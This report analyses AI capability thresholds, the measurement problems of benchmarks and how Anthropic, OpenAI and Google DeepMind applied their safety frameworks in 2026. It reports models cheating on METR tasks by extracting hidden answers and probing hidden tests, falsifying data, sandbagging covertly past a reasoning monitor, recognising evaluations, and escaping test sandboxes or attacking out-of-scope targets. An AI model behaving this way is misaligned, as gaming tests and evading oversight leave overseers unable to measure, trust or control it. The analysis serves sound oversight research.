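A model can stay under a limit on its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and still complete some tasks as long as the limit. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. That is well under a 40-hour limit, but a logistic curve through those two points, plotted against the logarithm of task length, suggests the model might already complete about a third of 40-hour tasks. If one success is enough to cause a disaster, the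 limit should use a lower success rate than 50%.

However, an attacker can't turn a one-in-three chance of success into near certainty just by trying again. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed on another third, so repeated attempts would have helped only with the rest.

### One model, three results

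In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

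A model's success rate can depend heavily on how testers score cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 3 out of 10 if testers count cheating as failure, 8 out of 10 if they count it as success, and 3 out of 5 if they exclude the tasks where it cheated. The table shows this invented example alongside METR's actual results for Sol.

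| How testers treat cheating | Success rate in the invented example | Sol's 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Result under a 40-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 30% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Limit respected |
| Thrown out | 60% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Limit broken |
| As success | 80% | Over 270 hours | Not given | Limit broken |

With a hard limit of 40 hours, this choice alone would have determined whether the developer continued or stopped. The confidence intervals don't show whether the limit was reached either, because the interval for the lowest estimate reaches exactly 40 hours and the one for the middle estimate starts far below it.

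Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that METR normally counts cheating as failure, which puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. This is sensible for comparing products, because a model gets no credit for breaking the rules. It is less safe for checking a limit, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so the score can understate its ability. Counting cheating as success can overstate that ability, although getting around a test's defences is a worrying skill in its own right. Discarding the affected runs left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

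A better rule would require testers to treat these runs as missing data, close the loopholes, and run the tasks again while the developer waits. METR believes that prompts and task wording also affect how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions might help. But repeating the tests takes time, and the next model may find new loopholes.

METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. This conclusion was reasonable, but it depended on the kind of judgment experts make under continuous monitoring. A 40-hour limit could not have been applied because there was no valid measurement to compare with it.

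### Too few long tasks

Even without cheating, METR's tests couldn't have measured a 40-hour horizon well. METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of the 228 took people eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. It later warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable.

The choice of tasks also affects the results for weaker models. With the new collection of tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes such changes mainly to the tasks and to random variation between runs. A three-hour limit would therefore have permitted GPT-5 in December 2025 and prohibited it in January 2026, although the model was the same.

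The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons assuming that METR's human times might be systematically wrong by as much as people's times differ from one another. An error of that size would move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so Sol's lowest estimate could be anywhere from 5 to 26 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore much more reliable for measuring how fast models improve than for determining whether a model has reached a given number of hours.

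The same proportional increase in task length can also add different amounts of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This complicates any safety margin that developers calculate as a multiple of the measured horizon.

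METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Such tasks are closer to real research, but people have to grade them, so testing is slower and graders may disagree.

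Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google suggesting that models can handle only much shorter tasks in real research. METR partly agrees. It has found that models do worse on messy tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. These findings are a good reason not to treat a 40-hour horizon as equivalent to a researcher's working week. They are less reassuring about hacking, because success in real hacking is often as clear-cut as in a benchmark.

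### Tests that wear out or contain errors

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected the set in between, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But the corrections can't plausibly explain most of the rise.

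A saturated test can still show that a model has passed a low limit, but not whether it has passed a higher one. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest effort setting OpenAI tried. OpenAI has retired the two tests it used to identify a High level of cyber capability. In biology, it replaced two of its three tests for the Critical level with three new ones.

OpenAI set provisional pass marks for the new tests, based on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. In one test, a model must predict how mutations change the function of a human protein. Astra scored 0.40, below the pass mark of 0.60. It is hard to know whether 0.60 represents the same level of danger as the pass mark on the test this one replaced. OpenAI had begun working on the replacements before it tested Astra, so there is no reason to suspect that it chose them to suit the result. Still, a developer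 that replaces its tests so often can't say that it set the pass marks long in advance.

Some benchmarks are faulty from the start. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. The company examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had checks that rejected correct solutions. A limit based on this test would have let through models that were more capable than their scores suggested.

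Faults can also inflate a score. In one of the biology tests that OpenAI retired, a model has to identify which of five candidate proteins bind to a target. The testers didn't tell the model that only one does, but a variable name in the test environment included "single_true", and some unfinished versions of the model inferred what it meant. OpenAI discovered this by reading the transcripts. Anyone who enforces a limit should read them too, because the score alone would not have revealed the leak.

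### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes even a well-designed test harder to interpret. Its rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run that Apollo Research and OpenAI studied in 2025. OpenAI later gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol 54,218 tasks from its employees' past work, in a simulated version of their computer systems. Astra's written reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol.

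Apollo Research found much higher rates of awareness in its own tests for deception and sabotage. At a very high effort setting, Astra showed awareness in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Astra rarely misbehaved in these tests. In one simulated research task, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo had only three days, and it concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

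All these rates cover only what a model writes down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied six models using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. In every model, a probe could tell test prompts from ordinary ones, with a score above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe may pick up differences in style rather than anything like a belief that a test is under way. Even so, a model that never mentions a test may still be treating it differently. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often showed awareness of being tested.

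A model can internally distinguish tests from real use without behaving differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models, in which different measures of awareness were only weakly related and one of 15 correlations was statistically significant. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) adds that a model's behaviour depends on how it interprets the test, so the overall rate of test awareness is a poor guide to behaviour.

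OpenAI's idea of blocking further progress when a model recognises tests too often could give different results depending on the test. With a 10% threshold, Astra would pass on OpenAI's own simulation but fail badly on Apollo's tests. The rule would have to specify the test, the effort setting and the kind of awareness that counts.

### Good behaviour is easier to fake than ability

A model that recognises a test can behave well for as long as the test lasts, so every favourable result in a test of behaviour is open to doubt. In a test of ability, only failures are open to doubt, because the model can fail on purpose but can't demonstrate an ability it lacks.

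An invented calculation shows how much a clean result loses. Suppose testers think there is a 50% chance that a model is badly aligned. A badly aligned model that doesn't recognise the test misbehaves 90% of the time, one that does recognise it never misbehaves, and a well-aligned model never misbehaves at all. If the model can't recognise the test, a clean result lowers the chance of bad alignment to

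0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 9%.

If a badly aligned model recognises half of all tests, it gives a clean result 55% of the time, and the chance falls only to

0.5 × 0.55 / (0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 1) = 35%.

If it recognises every test, the chance stays at 50%, however many tests it passes.

Bad behaviour in a test can be ambiguous too. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to be open by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Its reasoning often included the possibility that the environment was simulated. The result would be less alarming if Astra attacked only when it had correctly identified the targets as fake. But the institute notes that models from other developers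 had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before acting outside their permitted scope.

Testers can also miss an ability because a model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to do this on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning for signs of sandbagging caught fewer than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag covertly. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment doesn't show that it would choose to hide its ability.

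Under a hard limit, these results affect the decision to stop a developer less than the decision to let it continue. The decision to stop can rest on an ability the model has demonstrated, which it can't fake by knowing it is being tested. The decision to continue often depends on evidence that the model behaves well, and test awareness weakens that evidence most. 80,000 Hours likes the logic of safety checkpoints but considers today's safety tests too weak to support them. That criticism also applies more to the decision to let a developer continue.

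### How to make the tests more dependable

Realistic tests make a model less likely to recognize that it is being tested. In OpenAI's simulation of its employees' work, another model was shown pairs of real and simulated records and misidentified the real one 42.6% of the time. Guessing would have been wrong 50% of the time, so the simulation was fairly realistic. Astra had 34 serious misconduct flags, compared with 73 for Sol. It still had about 57% fewer than Sol among tasks where neither model mentioned a test. This is better evidence than a staged scenario, but either model may have recognized a test without writing that down.

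Using several independent tests makes a developer less dependent on any one of them, but somebody must decide how to combine the results. OpenAI treats Astra as having a High level of biological capability because it exceeded the pass marks on three of four tests. A stricter rule would make the developer stop after a bad result on any test. If each of four tests had a 5% chance of a false alarm, and their errors were independent, that rule would stop a harmless model about 19% of the time. In practice the errors are often related, since a model that recognises one test may well recognise the others.

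Conservative scoring gives the model credit for whatever the testers can't rule out. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the pass mark of 80%. But its safety training had led it to refuse many questions or answer them only in part. When OpenAI counted all of these as correct, the score rose to 90%. This protects against underestimating the model, but it also makes a model trained to refuse more often look more dangerous. Testing a version without the refusal training gives a cleaner measurement, and OpenAI did this for several of its biology tests.

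Outside testers have less reason to want a particular result, but they depend on the developer for access and time. METR evaluated Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR says that OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, but also that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR's later study of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic had the same limitation. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's statement that the published version leaves out some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk.

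Trials that compare volunteers with and without a model are the most direct way to measure how much it helps people do harm. OpenAI says further laboratory studies of this kind might change its view of Astra's biological capability. But these trials need many volunteers. If 10% of volunteers succeed without the model, a trial needs about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20%, and nearly 700 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a rise to 15%.

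A trial of that size could take months, and developers may have a stronger model by the time it ends. Its most lasting use may be to calibrate quicker tests, by showing how much real help a model with a given benchmark score provides. Testers could then run the quick test on each new model, at least until models score near its maximum.

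## What have companies done on reaching their own thresholds?

By the end of 2026, frontier models had reached several of the trigger thresholds that their developers had set. Anthropic published the first framework of such thresholds in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. METR compared company policies and found that eight of them, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, contain conditions for halting development. The details that determine what these conditions mean in practice differ a good deal between the three companies.

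### The frameworks in force

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has gone through eight revisions, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. It covers four dangers:

- *Known weapons.* A model significantly helps people with a basic technical education to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
- *New weapons.* A model can stand in for the scarce specialists, perhaps some hundreds of people, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon with effects on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.
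- *Sabotage.* A model has enough access and autonomy that it could plausibly do hidden damage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- *Automated research.* Models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress has doubled in pace, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research.

Anthropic counts the pace of progress as doubled only if one year brings two normal years' growth. If compute and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows by a factor of 9, so a year at double the pace would have to bring growth by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. The company compares the pace with both the progress it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest such progress it has seen over at least three model generations.

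Once a model crosses a threshold, Anthropic must mostly provide safeguards and information. For known weapons, it must maintain its ASL-3 protections, which include filters against dangerous requests, access controls and security against theft of the model's weights. For new weapons, it extends these protections to more uses. For automated research, it has promised to log and analyse all critical development work, pursue ambitious security projects and publish an externally reviewed risk report.

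Anthropic has to stop work in only two situations, both of which concern models past the automated-research threshold and depend on competitors. If it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can already make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs. Neither rule applies when several companies are close together and one of them has weak safeguards, which may well be the most dangerous situation.

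At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds little to the risk other companies already create.

OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, and in May 2026 the company still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The framework tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Models with "High" capability need adequate safeguards before release, and those with "Critical" capability also need them during development, so OpenAI would have to stop developing a "Critical"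 model if it lacked them. Management decides after hearing from an internal advisory group, as it did under the 2023 framework.

This makes the Critical level the closest thing to a hard limit in any of the three frameworks. But ailabwatch objects in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment." In the terms of the six-part rule for hacking tasks, OpenAI has specified what must stop but not the pass mark for resuming.

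OpenAI has also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk doesn't increase. 80,000 Hours paraphrases this as permission to cut corners because somebody else has, which leaves out the condition about overall risk. That condition may not restrict OpenAI much, though, because OpenAI could argue in good faith that weaker safeguards add little risk once a rival's unprotected model is available, and it would judge that argument itself.

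Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is still built around the company's critical capability levels. In the process described by Google DeepMind (2025), the company starts applying mitigations before a model reaches such a level and explicitly decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The April 2026 version added tracked capability levels in some areas. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk considers the tracked levels and a stronger security standard real improvements, but finds the new governance section thin and notes that the framework still relies on the company's own judgment.

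| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a crossing requires | Safeguards, monitoring and published risk reports | Safeguards before release (High) or during development (Critical) | Mitigations, some of them before the model reaches the level |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and trust | Management, advised by an internal group | Internal governance bodies |
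| Must anything stop? | Only in two situations that depend on rivals | Release or development, until management finds the safeguards adequate | Conditions for halting exist, and the company applies them |

### Crossings that added safeguards

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, which no earlier model had needed. The company could no longer rule out that Opus 4 could significantly help someone make a biological weapon, though it had not established that it could. OpenAI took the same precautionary approach when it treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology in July 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex as High capability in cybersecurity in February 2026. Google sped up its work on safeguards after Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks in spring 2025.

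In the Anthropic and OpenAI cases, the company announced the classification with the release, so crossing the threshold caused no visible interruption. A trigger threshold should work this way if the developer prepares in time. Treating a threshold as crossed when tests are inconclusive is also stricter than waiting for proof.

However, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4. The previous version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers its security had to withstand. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the filters than from an employee stealing the weights. The argument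 is reasonable, and the company called the change minor, but outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have met the older standard on the day it was due.

Anthropic had loosened its rules before. The first version of its policy required tests every three months and a buffer to cover models trained with up to six times more effective compute. Anthropic (2026) lists the lapses the company found after a year. One round of tests finished three days late, some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, and in one area the company had not designed its tests to establish the buffer. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval to six months and dropped the fixed buffer. It said it did so because frequent deadlines had led to rushed tests and the science wasn't mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be.

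Under the original policy, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would have triggered stronger protections automatically. After the same revision, it triggered only more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic had concluded that the ability, at the level it had first described, didn't justify ASL-3. Early thresholds were partly guesses, so some were bound to be too strict. But no outsider had to approve the loosening of any of these rules, and a company will usually notice that a rule is too strict sooner than it notices that one is too lax.

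### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. This commitment implied a pause if the measures weren't ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment.

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. Total risk depends on what every developer does, so if a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. The company admitted that this situation had not yet arisen, so it was withdrawing a promise it expected to regret before that promise had required it to pause.

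A second reason was honesty, because the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold when doing so would have triggered very expensive protections or a halt. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argued that the most demanding security standards aren't achievable at present. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic previously included protection against theft by state-level attackers in its own future obligations, but now only recommends it for the whole industry.

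The critics objected first to the breach of trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic's defenders can point to an escape clause. The 2023 version let the company loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was on course to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it do so whenever a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. The pledge had therefore always been conditional, but the condition appeared only in a footnote, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct people who thought the pledge was binding.

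Williams and Freund were at first critical of Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause, but ended up mildly in favour. They thought the company could have kept the pledge and honoured it, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an open change to using the escape clause, because the clause would have rewarded the company for arguing that its models added little risk. They also value the roadmap of safety goals that Anthropic added, against which it grades itself, and the new risk reports, which come out every three to six months and cover some internal models as well as public ones.

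Their case for dropping the pledge is strongest if nobody expected Anthropic to keep it. But they also think the pledge was useful, because a company that breaks its own promise by releasing a model attracts scrutiny, and a company that pauses gives everyone else a believable warning. A risk report in which a company calls the danger unacceptable and then justifies going ahead will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitment without the extra openness.

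One of their criticisms is now somewhat weaker. They thought that if the problem was collective, Anthropic should push much harder for regulation. In November, Amodei called for a law that would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Such a law would impose on everyone roughly the rule that Anthropic would no longer accept alone.

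### The threshold for automated research

Version 3.0 also changed a threshold that Anthropic's models were approaching. Williams and Freund explain that under the older policy, Anthropic would have had to make an affirmative case once a model could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely. An affirmative case identifies the main risks from a misaligned model and explains how the company has reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but added that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on assessments more subjective than it would like.

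Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the threshold with roughly the next one up, AI that compresses two years of progress into one. It had treated a similar doubt about biology as a reason to apply the stronger safeguards, but here it treated doubt as a reason not to apply the stricter requirement. In its favour, the company had already promised a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on the same day as its determination. Such a report covers much of the same ground as an affirmative case, so much of the analysis continued after the obligation to make that case ended.

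The replacement has also needed fixes. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant a doubling of progress, not of researchers' productivity. In July, it added that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but something else slowed it down enough to keep overall progress level. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize."

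METR (2026), an outside reviewer, examined Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it did not adequately support its finding about AI research. The report relied partly on a survey of how people at Anthropic used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier METR research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. METR also thought the argument did not account for the chance that AI would speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

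The dispute sharpened in November, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model, and decided that the model did not cross the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi calls that decision untenable because METR had estimated days earlier that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3.

An estimate of 1.9 is just short of a doubling, and the upper end is well past it. This doesn't prove that Mythos 5.2 crossed the threshold, because the estimate referred to a later internal model, which thezvi considers reasonably close to Mythos 5.2 in capability, and because a speed-up in research is not the same quantity as a doubling of overall progress. But it makes a confident denial hard to justify. If Anthropic had treated automated research as it treated biology in May 2025, when being unable to rule out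 a danger was enough, Mythos 5.2 would probably have counted as past the threshold. This matters because the two rules that can require Anthropic to stop apply only to models past this threshold.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a company stopping work because of its own threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had concluded the previous night that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the unreleased model. A model is at this level if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance.

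OpenAI paused all activities with Astra that didn't meet a new set of security requirements. These included isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, stronger protection of the weights and more monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that eleven days later, teams still couldn't resume Astra work until they had moved it to the new standard. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that however long the upgrades take, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads."

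This had most of the parts of a hard limit. OpenAI had defined the capability level beforehand, crossing it stopped specific work, and that work could resume once it met a security standard. The weaknesses were that OpenAI made every decision itself and was still developing the standard while applying it.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI had also begun to rewrite its framework because models were approaching or crossing its thresholds, many of which it first outlined in 2023. The changes it announced were stricter, with more monitoring and earlier safeguards, but a company that rewrites its framework when it already has a model at the top threshold knows which product the new rules will affect.

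OpenAI formally classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later, 27 days after it first announced a possible crossing of that threshold. It limited the full cyber functions to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Reaching the highest threshold in OpenAI's framework therefore delayed parts of the work for some weeks and restricted the product, but did not prevent its release.

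80,000 Hours presents the release as reckless because testers had told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe. That criticism is fair about alignment, where Apollo Research had found the evidence inconclusive. But the Critical threshold concerned what the model could do for an attacker, and OpenAI responded to that danger by restricting how the model could be used. Its framework had no comparable threshold for a model that might be faking its good behaviour in tests. The 2025 version lists sandbagging and the ability to get around safeguards only as research categories, for which OpenAI was still developing ways to measure the danger.

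### The halts of 2026, by cause

Six halts stand out in the record of 2026, five of them at OpenAI.

| When | What stopped | Main cause | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face attack in July | Some OpenAI workloads that could run code or reach the internet | Incident | Under stricter isolation and testing |
| From 7 August | Astra work below the new security standard | Threshold | As teams brought it up to the standard |
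| August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning for deployment, and OpenAI's largest planned run | Threshold and incident together | The large run restarted on 28 August |
| September | Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | Incident | After 11 days |
| Late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Judgment | OpenAI still described it as held back on 18 November |
| November | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | Judgment | January at the earliest |

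OpenAI paused work in September because of unauthorised internet access, although it had no numbered threshold for this. The pause stopped more work than the August measures had.

OpenAI's decision to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra was more unusual, because nothing had gone wrong outside the company and no one had announced that the model had passed a new capability threshold. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the halt to 28 September and attributes it to concerns raised by OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI later cited the decision as an example of holding back a model that needs more time to meet its safety standards, and added that requiring stronger evidence of alignment slows its releases. Shelving a release shortly before launch is costly, and staff argued for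 it without a specific number to support their case.

Anthropic's delay had even less to do with a threshold, since Amodei said that no incident or specific concern had prompted it. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company raised the safety and security standards it requires before training its next generation of models, and moved more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety work. It also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Before using major new algorithms in training, it now checks whether they would make models harder to monitor.

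The Responsible Scaling Policy required none of this. Anthropic did not consider its models to be past the automated-research threshold, so neither of the policy's rules about delay applied. The policy does allow the company to pause whenever it sees fit, which Anthropic made explicit in April after readers asked for clarity. A company can still stop after abandoning its pledge to do so, which weakens the claim that version 3.0 made delays unthinkable. But no one can tell from a halt of this kind what would cause the next one. Amodei has also written that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely, but there is no test for when that red line has been crossed.

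Amodei called the six-week delay substantial, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors did not regard the delay as a serious loss. The rise doesn't show that the delay did no harm, because the company had been listed for less than two weeks and one day's price reflects many things.

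### How often a crossing stopped work

The three companies had five clear threshold crossings between spring 2025 and September 2026, counting Google's alert threshold. Each time, the company responded with extra safeguards or faster work on them. Only Astra's crossing led to an announced halt, which was partial and lasted weeks.

A threshold played a part in only two of the six halts. The other four came from incidents or from the judgment of people inside the companies. In 2026, then, the thresholds worked mainly as reminders to have protections ready, and most halts came from something close to monitoring with gradual response. The numbers are too small to generalize from, and they cover mainly one company over a few months. They also don't show that thresholds are useless for stopping work, because no crossing except Astra's was at a level where the rules would have required development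 to stop.

Rule changes are harder to count, because companies revise their frameworks often and for many reasons. Two changes, both by Anthropic, came close enough to a threshold to matter. Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before it first had to meet it, and it replaced the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher two weeks after admitting that it could hardly rule out having reached it. OpenAI released its April 2025 framework three months before its first High classification in biology, but that gap is too long to show much. It would be unfair to infer a motive from dates alone, and Anthropic published its reasons each time. But a limit can't bind a developer that is free to change it when its model has almost reached it.

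### What self-reports leave out

Nearly everything in this record comes from the companies themselves. They announce when they have decided that a threshold was crossed, but outsiders have no list of the times a result came close and staff decided it didn't count. Anthropic has acknowledged that its old policy created an incentive for such decisions.

Thresholds are harder to apply when tests have no pass mark. In one exercise, expert teams used Mythos 5.2 to work on difficult biological tasks. No submission has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the company's threshold for new weapons. thezvi agrees with the decision but notes that nobody has said how much higher the numbers would have to be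 to change it.

Companies also choose when to disclose. KTVU reports that on 18 September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*, Google revealed that Gemini had broken into three companies during a cybersecurity test in May. Anyone counting Google's incidents in August from its own announcements would have missed these three.

Companies also choose which reasons to give. When OpenAI cited its September pause to argue for common standards, it said it had stopped for safety and security work and did not mention the model that had got onto the internet. No public document can show what would have happened without the safety concerns. If a run was going to start late anyway because the chips or data weren't ready, the company could present the delay as caution, and the public couldn't tell the difference.

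Anthropic has gone further than most companies in letting others check its work. METR was able to criticize the February report because Anthropic gave METR access. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an outside review, and at least 200 employees see each risk report in full. But the policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits important information, and people inside Anthropic decide whether a report meets both conditions. The yearly outside audit checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right.

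Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) shows how hard self-assessment is even when a company is frank. Two of the thresholds it applies had changed since the previous report. Its listed limitations include that models may have stronger hidden capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes. It also contains Claude's review of the risk assessment. That review may catch errors but can hardly count as independent.

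Models' ability to recognise tests has since become a larger problem. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened test environment, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the environment in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. However, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were being evaluated than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The escape rates alone don't show how much of the fall comes from greater respect for boundaries and how much from recognising the test.

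## What can continuous monitoring catch, and how fast?

Most of the halts in 2026 followed an incident or a judgment by company staff, not the crossing of a threshold. This supports monitoring only if people notice trouble early and act on it, and that year's incidents are a test of both.

### What a fixed limit would miss

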